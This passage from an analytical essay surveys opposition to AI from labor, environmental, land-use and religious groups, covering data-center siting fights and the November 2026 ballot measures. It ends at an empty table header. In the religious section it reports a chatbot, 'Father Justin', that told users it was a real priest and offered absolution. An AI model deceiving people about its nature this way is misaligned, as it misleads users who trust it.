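The evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring findings, but the hiring result agrees with the payroll study.

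The two findings are compatible. A graduate who stays in school or takes a restaurant job because they can't find a junior programming job isn't counted as unemployed. A fall in hiring can therefore hurt people at the start of their careers for some time before general unemployment rises.

The measured harm to employment is concentrated among people in their early twenties in certain occupations, while the anger extends across a generation that includes 14-year-olds who have never had a job. Gallup also cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of work hours in 2025, up from 4.1%, which is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers. But the estimate covers only workers' use of AI, so it would miss tasks that employers had handed over to AI entirely. Young people may also be reacting to the effects they expect AI to have on future jobs. AI models have become much more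 capable since the payroll study, and people choosing a career have to guess what employers will need in ten years.

### Why most unions want terms and not a halt

A union has power over employers because they need its members' labor. It can make a studio pay for a digital replica, but it can't stop OpenAI from training models. Even in film production, an outright ban on AI would be impossible for any union to negotiate, according to TheWrap. Some union members also use AI and want to keep using it. In an American Federation of Teachers press release, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, rejects a total ban and asks for a balance between AI's benefits and harms.

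Other workers earn their living from the industry's growth. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* describes North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents more than 3 million workers, as one of the most vocal supporters of data centers. The electrical workers' union tells members to oppose moratorium bills because the bills "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs", according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Lynch, who wanted action from Newsom, doesn't support a moratorium on data centers either.

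Some unions are exceptions. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants back a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data center construction. But the pause would end once federal safeguards were in place, so it is partly a way to get those safeguards.

The Luddites, the standard historical comparison, also mostly wanted terms on how machines were used. They were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, and their name now stands for hatred of technology, though many were skilled machine operators. In Nottinghamshire they tended to spare the knitting frames of employers who paid the customary rates, and broke those of employers who cut pay or used untrained labor to make shoddy goods. Unions were illegal, so the workers had no lawful way to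 bargain together, whereas a modern union with a similar complaint can file for arbitration. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged more than a dozen men at York the following year.

The labor strand's preference for terms limits any alliance with safety advocates. Both strands can support testing, human oversight and liability for companies, but they want different outcomes. An AI proven to be safe and able to do every job would satisfy the safety strand and confirm the labor strand's worst fears. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would let McClatchy keep using its rewriting tool. A union might still support the freeze, because it would delay systems that could replace more of its members. But if a union wins its members a share of the profits from AI, they have a reason to want those profits to grow.

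Some labor leaders now take the danger of advanced AI seriously in its own right. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes Weingarten as saying in September 2026 that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". Safety advocates can reasonably count her as an ally on regulation, but she doesn't advocate a ban.

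## Opposition to data centers on environmental and land-use grounds

Some opponents try to stop data centers on environmental grounds, and others on land-use grounds. Environmental opponents object to the emissions, water use and new gas-fired power plants that data centers bring, wherever companies build them. Land-use opponents focus on the local effects of a particular data center, and they complain about noise, higher power bills, lost farmland, secret negotiations and tax breaks.

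Environmental and land-use opponents differ on the sixth sorting question, about what would make the complaint vanish, because moving a project usually satisfies only the land-use opponents. If a developer moves a gas-powered data center from a Virginia suburb to an empty part of Wyoming, the suburb's homeowners get what they wanted, but a climate campaigner still objects because the turbines emit as much carbon dioxide as before. If the developer instead keeps the site and runs it on solar power and batteries, the campaigner may be satisfied, but the homeowners still hear the cooling fans.

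The test is harder to apply to objections about power bills and water, because the answer depends on how far the project moves. A utility that builds lines and power plants for a data center often recovers part of the cost from its other customers, so moving the project to the next town on the same network may not lower anyone's bill. Water shortages are also regional, so someone who worries about a shrinking aquifer in Arizona might accept the same building beside one of the Great Lakes.

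Polls don't show how large each strand is. Fortune (2026) cites an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. Most opponents may object to data centers anywhere, or they may fear that the next one will be built near them. The Week's *The data center backlash* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of voters didn't want a data center in their area, but people in either strand could give that answer. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 39% of Americans thought data centers were bad for the environment and 38% thought they raised home energy costs, so a leading complaint of each strand is about equally common.

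Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied what people write about data centers on the discussion site Reddit. They collected 798 posts with 102,328 comments and used a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, to label each post as for, against or neither. It labeled 31% as against and 12% as in favor, and the opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments. The researchers then used software to group the opposing posts by their reasons:

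| Main theme of opposing posts | Share |
|---|---|
| Use of water and electricity | 43% |
| Secrecy and the approval process | 34% |
| Calls for political action, such as a construction pause | 13% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8% |

Many posts about water and electricity complained that a data center would take these resources from the community, which is a local grievance, so the first and second rows don't cleanly separate the environmental strand from the land-use strand. The researchers also instructed the model to count posts that voiced concern about water or power as opposition, which probably made that group larger. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users don't represent the people who live near data centers.

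### Electricity, emissions and water

In 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (176 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the total. The range is wide largely because it is hard to predict how many AI chips companies will install and how heavily they will use them.

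Gizmodo reports that data centers' electricity use has since risen by about 22% in a year. If it rose that fast every year from 2023, it would reach about 475 terawatt-hours in 2028, which is within the range. Gizmodo also cites a forecast of much slower growth, in which use doubles or triples over the next ten years. Even tripling would require growth of only about 12% a year.

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that they produce about 0.5% of carbon emissions from burning fuel. Koyama and colleagues cite a much higher projection, that data centers would produce 3.2% of global carbon emissions in 2025 and 14% by 2040. These figures are hard to believe because power plants produce less than half of the world's carbon emissions, so an industry that uses 1.5% of the electricity should account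 for well under 1% of emissions unless its power is unusually dirty.

A data center's electricity use can be small nationally but very large for the town that hosts it. One Reddit user wrote that an 800-megawatt data center in Independence, Missouri, would use nearly five times as much power as the city's homes, businesses and public buildings combined. The plan's first phase included 15 gas turbines. Environmental opponents object to such turbines partly because a gas plant can run for decades, even if the AI demand that justified it disappears.

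Water use follows a similar pattern. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is about 200 liters per person, less than the average American uses at home in a day. The power plants that supplied the data centers consumed about twelve times as much. Safety advocates who dismiss concerns about water are therefore right about the national total, but each data center draws from a particular river or aquifer, where its use may matter a great deal.

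It is often impossible to check how much water data centers use, because companies don't report it consistently for each site. California and Iowa have passed reporting requirements, but bills in Congress haven't become law. A figure for water alone could also mislead, because evaporative cooling consumes water but saves electricity, while closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid and may need more power. A developer can therefore promise to use almost no water without mentioning any extra electricity. Koyama and colleagues want companies to disclose both water and electricity use for every facility.

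### Environmental demands and the industry's reply

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, including Food & Water Watch, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. The civil rights organisation NAACP took narrower action in 2025, threatening to sue Elon Musk's company xAI for running gas turbines in Memphis without permits. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces part of the present opposition to Black environmental organisers' years-long fight against pollution.

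Environmental groups have also joined local campaigns. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes a climate movement energized by these fights as national climate policy stalls. In Virginia, the Data Center Reform Coalition has brought environmental and conservation groups together with homeowners' associations since 2023, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Such alliances give environmental groups campaigns they can win, but blocking a project doesn't help the climate if the developer just builds it elsewhere.

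The industry replies that it can reduce the harm without a halt. In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to seek electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, so that households wouldn't pay for them. In June Google promised to use air cooling or recycled water where watersheds are at high risk. Both companies also promised to replenish water and report their water use. Defenders of data centers say other industries use more water for less benefit. One Reddit post claimed that Arizona's data centers generate 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as its golf courses.

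Microsoft's pledge would address the complaint about bills if regulators approved such rates, and Google's would help where water is scarcest. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can replenish water far from the river it draws on. Some of the published figures are also hard to apply to a local site. Amazon reports that its data centers withdraw an average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, a 100-megawatt facility running all year would withdraw about 105 million liters, but residents can't estimate a local site's withdrawals this way without knowing its electricity use, and the site may differ from the average.

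These pledges would not remove any gas turbines. Google also buys large amounts of solar power, but its data centers run at night too, so the local grid may still burn gas to supply them. A national moratorium has a similar weakness, because companies could respond by building in countries with dirtier power. Building abroad would be harder than moving to the next county, though, especially for companies that want to keep their most valuable chips in the United States.

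### How a siting fight unfolds

Land-use opponents usually fight one project at a time, and what they can win depends on how early they hear about it. Developers start in private, taking options on land, often through intermediaries, and negotiating with utilities and officials under confidentiality agreements. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, cites research on Oregon, where officials and companies settled tax incentives, power supply and land use together, which helped make projects seem already decided by the planning hearing. In Waterloo, Iowa, the city had promised a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar before residents found out.

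The public announcement comes next, and residents may miss it if they have no local newspaper. Miklian found that in 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had covered the county's first project by the month it was announced, compared with 40% of counties with fewer outlets. When reporters gave the date of an upcoming meeting, they typically did so 12 days ahead. Even with coverage, approval can come quickly. The council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data center in September 2025, and resident Mike Swartz later said the speed of the project had "blindsided" people.

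Opponents then speak at a hearing, where a council or planning board decides whether to rezone the land or grant a permit. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) quotes Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, as saying that local governments judge a data center as they would a Walmart. A council can therefore consider noise, traffic and the loss of farmland, but it has no obvious legal basis for refusing a permit because AI might be dangerous. Homeowners with time to attend have disproportionate influence at these hearings. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed council members who had approved a $6 billion data center. A few opponents elsewhere have turned to crime, including the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home, threats to officials and break-ins at data center sites.

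The council may adopt a moratorium instead of deciding at once, but a moratorium often comes too late to stop the project that caused the dispute. A developer with a permit generally has the right to build under the rules in force when the council granted the permit. In March 2026 the council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously adopted a 180-day pause on new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but two projects already in the permitting process could continue. Independence also adopted a pause but exempted a project by the AI cloud company Nebius that was already under review.

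The losing side in a zoning decision may sue. In 2025 Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center in which OpenAI and Oracle are partners. The developer sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead under conditions. A small township can hardly afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars at stake. Residents sometimes win in court. The same year, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a huge data center complex near the Manassas battlefield because Prince William County hadn't given proper notice of the hearing.

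Finally, a state can override the local decision, which lawyers call preemption. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts large data centers from city and county zoning, so its councils can't use the powers that Birmingham's did. President Trump also backs the industry. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) quotes him as saying that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor".

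New York has used state power in the opposite direction. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* describes a pause that Governor Kathy Hochul imposed through an executive order, signed on July 14, 2026. The order suspends state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. The legislature had passed a moratorium bill, but Hochul decided to act on her own instead, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*.

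Hochul's reasons came from both strands. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that she named utility bills, water and noise. She wants to use the year to write rules. Her press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, also promises localities a way to obtain millions of dollars from new projects. That promise makes sense only if the state expects to approve more data centers afterwards.

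### What local restrictions achieve

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, tried to find out when local resistance succeeds. He combined four public sources into a list of 2,191 data center projects and matched them by county to 603 moratoria and other restrictions. Local governments in 445 counties adopted the restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. The rise is surely real, but the size of the jump may be partly due to the method. The systematic search for restrictions ran from May to July 2026 and may have missed older ones that had expired.

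More than half of the 445 counties had no recorded project when they adopted their first restriction. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the same trend of governments regulating before developers arrive.

After a project is announced, councils tend to act quickly or not at all. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction. In the six months beginning with the month of an announcement, the rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than in comparable counties without a newly announced project. In the next six months, the difference fell to 0.38 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

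This result shows when councils act. The evidence that residents can stop a project by acting within six months is weaker. Developers had started building 16% of the projects in counties with an early restriction and 47% of the others, but they had announced most of the first group in 2026 and had had little time to build. After Miklian accounted for announcement date and project size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none.

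Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the restrictions caused it. Developers cancelled 24 projects in the early-restriction group, and ten of those have a recorded cancellation date before the restriction. Trouble with financing or a grid connection can end a project that a council also opposes. The matching is also crude, because a moratorium in one city counts for a project elsewhere in the same county even if it doesn't apply there.

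Miklian found that restrictions worked less well where residents had organised first, the opposite of what he expected. In counties with opposition recorded before the restriction, developers had started 17 of 71 projects, compared with only one of 39 in counties without any. Protest probably didn't help the developers. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents a specific project to oppose, but also exempts that project from a moratorium on new applications, as happened in Birmingham.

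The evidence that restrictions spread from county to county is suggestive at best, although the paper's summary describes a strong spillover between neighbors. The relevant test covered counties that shared both a border and an opposition group with a county that had recently acted. These counties adopted five first restrictions in 54 county-months, far above the usual rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, and Miklian calls the test inconclusive. Waterloo paused new applications seven weeks after a nearby county did, which looks like imitation, but its residents had their own reason to be angry, and neighboring counties often face the same developers.

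Data Center Watch counts opposition groups and disrupted projects, which gives another measure of the opposition's strength. It is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security firm, and its staff help clients judge the political risks to data centers. The firm has a commercial interest in making those risks seem important, though its clients also need accurate figures. In 2025, Data Center Watch had identified at least 188 opposition groups, according to S&P Global. By the end of March 2026, it counted 833 in 49 states, more than double the number three months earlier. The count doesn't show how many members the groups have.

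Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. These totals include projects that were only delayed, though headlines often describe the whole sum as "blocked". The largest American technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers, so the opposition has disrupted the expansion but has not come close to stopping it.

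### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of communities decided ballot questions about data centers, and nearly every community chose the more restrictive side. Miklian counts 42 questions and no industry wins. But Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an analysis for the election website Ballotpedia, counts 41 measures and one industry win, in Harwood. CNBC also counted 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

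Splitting the results by type shows where the two counts differ:

| Type of question and result | Miklian's count | Ballotpedia's count |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a restriction or a statement of opposition | 29 | 27 |
| Voters rejected a restriction | 0 | 1 (Harwood) |
| Voters rejected a proposal that favored data centers | 13 | 13 |
| Voters approved a proposal that favored data centers | 0 | 0 |
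| Total | 42 | 41 |

The disagreement about exceptions is over Harwood, where the measure covered large industrial projects of every kind. Miklian probably left it out because he counted only questions specifically about data centers. He also counts two more successful restrictions than Ballotpedia does. Most of the 42 proposals in his summary were to restrict data centers, and voters approved those, although the summary says that voters rejected all 42 "data center proposals".

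The vote in Harwood, North Dakota, was only a small win for the data center industry. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large project. The measure wouldn't have affected the data center already under way. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed it because he thought the requirements would cost too much for a small city and burden other businesses. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it for much of the defeat.

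The restrictions that passed vary greatly in strength. Ballotpedia's list includes five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, but also two advisory votes in Illinois with no legal force. A measure in Perry, Ohio, only requires developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Supporters of that measure may have wanted a better deal for the town, not a ban.

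Opposition crossed party lines. Among the places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican and nine Democratic. The restrictive side won 80% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won easily, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had. The results are a poor guide to how the whole country would vote, because they come from places where a data center was already controversial enough to reach the ballot, and about half of the measures were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

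The industry won more clearly on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas. Residents had collected signatures to overturn two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, lease the property to the developer's companies and accept agreed payments from them in place of taxes. Voters upheld the financing (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Construction had begun earlier in the year, and the vote didn't directly decide whether the data center would go ahead.

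Two more votes are due in December, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. Stark Power plans to build one there but still needs the city's approval, so this vote, unlike Harwood's, could stop a particular project.

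## Religious opposition to AI

Religious critics mostly complain that AI encourages people to think less of human beings. They blame developers, employers, and users who ask a machine for things they believe should come from other people or from God. They want limits on what AI may decide and whom it may imitate, and they pursue these limits through preaching, official teaching, letters to politicians and talks with AI companies. They include popes, Southern Baptist pastors, rabbis and Muslim jurists. Most accept many uses of AI, and few reject it outright.

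The answer to the sixth sorting question, what would make the complaint vanish, differs for three religious objections. Better treatment of workers would largely answer the objection that AI degrades human dignity and labor, but not the objection to machines that act as friends, counselors or priests. Some believers also object to the aim of building a superior being. Proof that such a being was safe might strengthen this objection, because people would have more reason to depend on the being.

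### The Vatican's argument about dignity and work

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, sets out all three objections. The Vatican's doctrine office and its culture and education office wrote the note, and Pope Francis approved it that January.

The argument starts from the meaning of "intelligence". Engineers usually judge intelligence by performance, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. In Catholic teaching, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and the ability to recognise what is true and good. A machine could therefore outperform people at every task without being intelligent in this sense. The note applies this even to a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent, so progress in AI can't refute the argument. The argument also doesn't show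 that AI will stay weak, since a system could do someone's job without being intelligent in the Catholic sense.

The Vatican worries that people who judge minds by performance will judge one another the same way. It holds that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and doesn't depend on skill, so an unconscious patient has the same dignity as a programmer. If employers value people only for their output, that value will fall as machines improve.

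The Vatican shares many of the labor strand's complaints about work, including surveillance, the loss of skills, and jobs that force people to keep up with machines. But it regards work as a path to personal growth as well as a source of income. Generous payments to people who lose their jobs to AI might satisfy some union members but wouldn't fully satisfy the Vatican, which says technology should not "increasingly" replace human work.

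It also holds that only a human can be morally responsible, and concludes that doctors must never delegate decisions about treatment to AI. One objection is that patients could die if a doctor overrules a machine that is usually right. A defender can reply that the doctor is free to take the machine's advice and still answer for the result. This reply works as long as the doctor can judge the advice. A doctor who approves whatever the system recommends because it has a better record is only nominally responsible.

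These objections don't amount to a case against AI as such, since the same note supports its use for diagnosis, farming and forecasting extreme weather, and for teaching as long as students still have a human teacher.

### Machines as companions, counselors and idols

The objection to artificial companions rests on the claim that AI can imitate empathy but can't feel it. The Vatican would welcome a system that helped lonely people meet others, but it warns against using AI to replace relationships with people or with God. It also calls passing AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes "a grave ethical violation".

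In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest, "Father Justin". The chatbot told users it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Within days the organisation removed the character's clerical collar and title, but it kept the chatbot as a lay character. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has said that he refused to authorise an AI avatar of himself that would give people personal audiences.

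Whether companion chatbots do the harm that the Vatican fears depends partly on how people use them. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of calling a friend loses human contact, but a person with nobody to call does not. The religious objection to a chatbot posing as a priest doesn't depend on how it affects users, because in Catholic teaching only an ordained man can give absolution.

Some religious critics consider it idolatry to look to AI for meaning or treat it as a greater being. The Vatican says AI may be more seductive than ancient idols because it can speak, or seem to. It adds that people who worship AI ultimately deify humanity, which made it.

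This condemns an attitude more clearly than it condemns any particular technology. A researcher who hopes that superintelligence will cure cancer, but doesn't want to worship it, isn't obviously an idolater. The note mentions AGI in this discussion but doesn't call for a ban on building it. Believers who want a ban therefore need a further argument, such as the danger of losing control of AGI.

The note only partly agrees with the safety strand about that danger. It says that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it considers misuse by malicious people more pressing. It also says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans assigned them. Safety advocates would dispute this, because they fear that training can give a model a goal nobody chose.

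### What Pope Leo has added

Leo made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the treatment of industrial workers. The new letter compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, which people in the Bible tried to build up to heaven. Catholic Outlook's commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that the encyclical differs from the 2025 note mainly in scope and authority.

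At the launch in May 2026, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he had reached this view after talking to industry leaders, some of whom warned about autonomous weapons that humans couldn't effectively govern. Three days before the launch, he told another Vatican conference that he wanted a "restored trust in technology", according to UGCC's *Pope* (2026). The two remarks differ in emphasis, but they are consistent if trust in technology depends on controlling it.

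Pope Leo XIV's policy demands also leave room for interpretation. *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (Winfield, 2026) reports that the encyclical calls for robust regulation and a slowdown. Yet in August the pope told Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). He asked them for laws that protect privacy, prevent the exploitation of users and require transparency. A slowdown would hinder at least some innovation, so both supporters and opponents of one can quote him.

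Leo has since moved closer to the safety strand. President Trump had called the idea of AI going rogue a hoax, and in September a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. Winfield reports that Leo said he wasn't in "panic mode" but that experts' concerns deserved serious attention and weren't "fake news". His answer goes further than the 2025 note, which treated such risks as less urgent than misuse, although a press conference answer carries much less authority than an encyclical.

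On October 30 Leo met AI researchers at the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he rejected legal personhood for AI because people harmed by a system might have to confront "a faceless entity" instead of a responsible human. He also said humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), his most urgent request was for international institutions that can put existing ethical principles into practice. Safety advocates want such institutions too, but Leo didn't say what powers they should have or ask them to prohibit superintelligence.

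### Evangelical, Jewish and Muslim positions

American evangelicals began making similar arguments before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities but denied it could ever have the worth of a person made in God's image. They accepted AI in medicine and at work but rejected its use for sexual pleasure. In 2023 the Convention passed a resolution at its annual meeting asking governments and companies to develop and regulate AI with great care. The resolution is easy to support but hard to enforce because it named no bill or forbidden system.

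In a May 2025 letter to President Trump, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, evangelical leaders who had advised him, urged the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. This is close to the Future of Life Institute's position, and an atheist could agree with all of it. Rodriguez and Moore's faith mattered mainly because it gave them access to a president who depends on evangelical voters.

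In January 2023, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council, and the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM. Its principles, which include transparency, inclusion and accountability, are broad enough for companies that sell AI to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of opposition.

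Like the Vatican, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which issues fatwas (opinions on Islamic law), objects to replacing people with AI. At a conference in Cairo in August 2025, its leaders accepted AI as a research aid but said it couldn't replace a mufti, the scholar who gives such opinions. A mufti has to understand the circumstances of the person asking, because the same question can call for different answers. A better chatbot might learn to ask about those circumstances, but it still couldn't take religious responsibility for the answer.

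In April 2023, ten rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community, based in New Square, New York, prohibited their followers from using AI in any form. They treated it as a spiritual danger, much as strict Hasidic communities treat the unfiltered internet. Theirs is the strictest position on this list, but it involves the smallest political demand, because they addressed only their own followers and didn't ask the government to stop anyone else.

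| Statement | Authority behind it | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) | Two Vatican offices, with the pope's approval | Keep humans responsible for decisions; don't present AI as a person |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) | Formal papal teaching | Regulation, independent oversight and a slowdown |
| Southern Baptist resolution (2023) | Opinion of the annual meeting; each church governs itself | Careful development and regulation |
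| Letter to Trump (2025) | Two prominent evangelical leaders | No uncontrollable AI smarter than humans |
| Rome Call (2020; Jewish and Muslim signatories 2023) | Voluntary pledge | Transparency, inclusion and accountability |
| Dar al-Ifta conference (2025) | Egypt's official fatwa body, whose opinions are normally advisory | Human muftis must stay in charge |
| Skver prohibition (2023) | Rabbis of one Hasidic community | Followers must not use AI |

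### What ordinary believers think

The leaders' statements don't show what their members believe. In 2023 the Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, found that about three in ten American Christians were hopeful that AI could do positive things in the world, compared with about four in ten non-Christians. The gap is modest, and faith may not explain it, because American Christians are older on average than non-Christians. The survey is also three years old, and many respondents had probably never used a chatbot.

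Objections to AI in religious roles are much more common. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said that AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God, and many of them must have been people with no religion. The result supports the second objection, to machines in roles that belong to people, but doesn't show whether believers want Congress to regulate AI companies.

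### Access to politicians and its limits

Religious leaders have better access to people in power than most opponents of AI. In August, Leo addressed legislators who had made human dignity and AI the theme of their annual meeting. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, said in a 2025 interview that the Church was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. But he didn't support a halt, and worried in the same interview that China would keep going if the United States paused.

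The Vatican can also put its objections directly to people who build AI. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) describes nearly a decade of talks, known as the Minerva Dialogues, between church leaders and executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. These contacts also let a company appear beside the pope without agreeing to slow down.

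The clearest example of an alliance with safety advocates is the October meeting, which the Future of Life Institute organised with the Pontifical Academy for Life. Catholic Culture lists the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the participants. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, had signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence. The institute gains the support of a moral authority whom conservatives may trust more than they trust researchers, and the Vatican gains technical advice. But if experts have shaped the pope's warnings, those warnings aren't independent evidence that the experts are right.

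Links with child-safety campaigns are weaker. Leo XIV asked legislators to support parents and warned of content that distorts young people's desires. In October 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Christian, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill would address part of the religious objection to artificial companionship, but its sponsors mainly cited suicide and sexual conversations, and bereaved parents did much of the campaigning. Hawley had already attacked transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, in a speech that September, so he probably reached his position without a church's persuasion.

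There is little evidence that religious bodies have changed AI policy through organised pressure. They have meetings, allies and sympathetic politicians, but it is hard to name a law passed because they asked for it. Trump heard from evangelical supporters in 2025 and from the pope in 2026, but was still dismissing calls for regulation that September.

Leo may have more effect on public opinion, though the closest precedent is discouraging. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares his focus on AI with Francis's on climate change. In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and colleagues used national surveys from before and after Francis's 2015 climate encyclical and found that knowing about it was not associated with a general rise in concern. Among people who had heard of it, liberals were more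 concerned about climate change and conservatives less, and conservative Catholics tended to see the pope as less credible on the subject. Americans were deeply divided by party over climate in 2015, whereas worry about AI still crosses party lines. Leo's public disagreement with Trump could change that, especially as the two had already quarreled over the war in Iran.

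## Where the strands overlap and conflict

The five strands give different answers to the six sorting questions:

| Strand | Complaint | Target | Demand | Where | Who takes part | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Advanced AI could kill everyone or escape control | Companies training the most capable models | A halt or strict limits | Legislatures, summits, company offices | Researchers, policy specialists, volunteers | Proof that advanced AI is safe |
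| Labor | Lost jobs, pay, bargaining power and credit | Employers, AI companies that use creative work | Guarantees, payment, a say | Contract talks, courts, legislatures | Unions, writers, artists, young people | Secure work and a fair share |
| Environmental | Emissions, water use, gas plants | Data centers anywhere | National moratorium, cleaner power | Congress, courts, local campaigns | Environmental groups | Clean power, little water use |
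| Land-use | Noise, bills, lost farmland, secrecy | One particular data center | Refusal, a pause or better terms | Councils, planning boards, ballots | Residents | Another site |
| Religious | AI lowers respect for people and replaces them | Developers, employers, users | Limits on what AI decides and imitates | Pulpits, official teaching, private talks | Clergy and believers | Human judgment and company kept for humans |

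Many campaigns mix these answers. Four lawful cases show how well the sorting copes:

| Case | Main complaint | Target | What would end it | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
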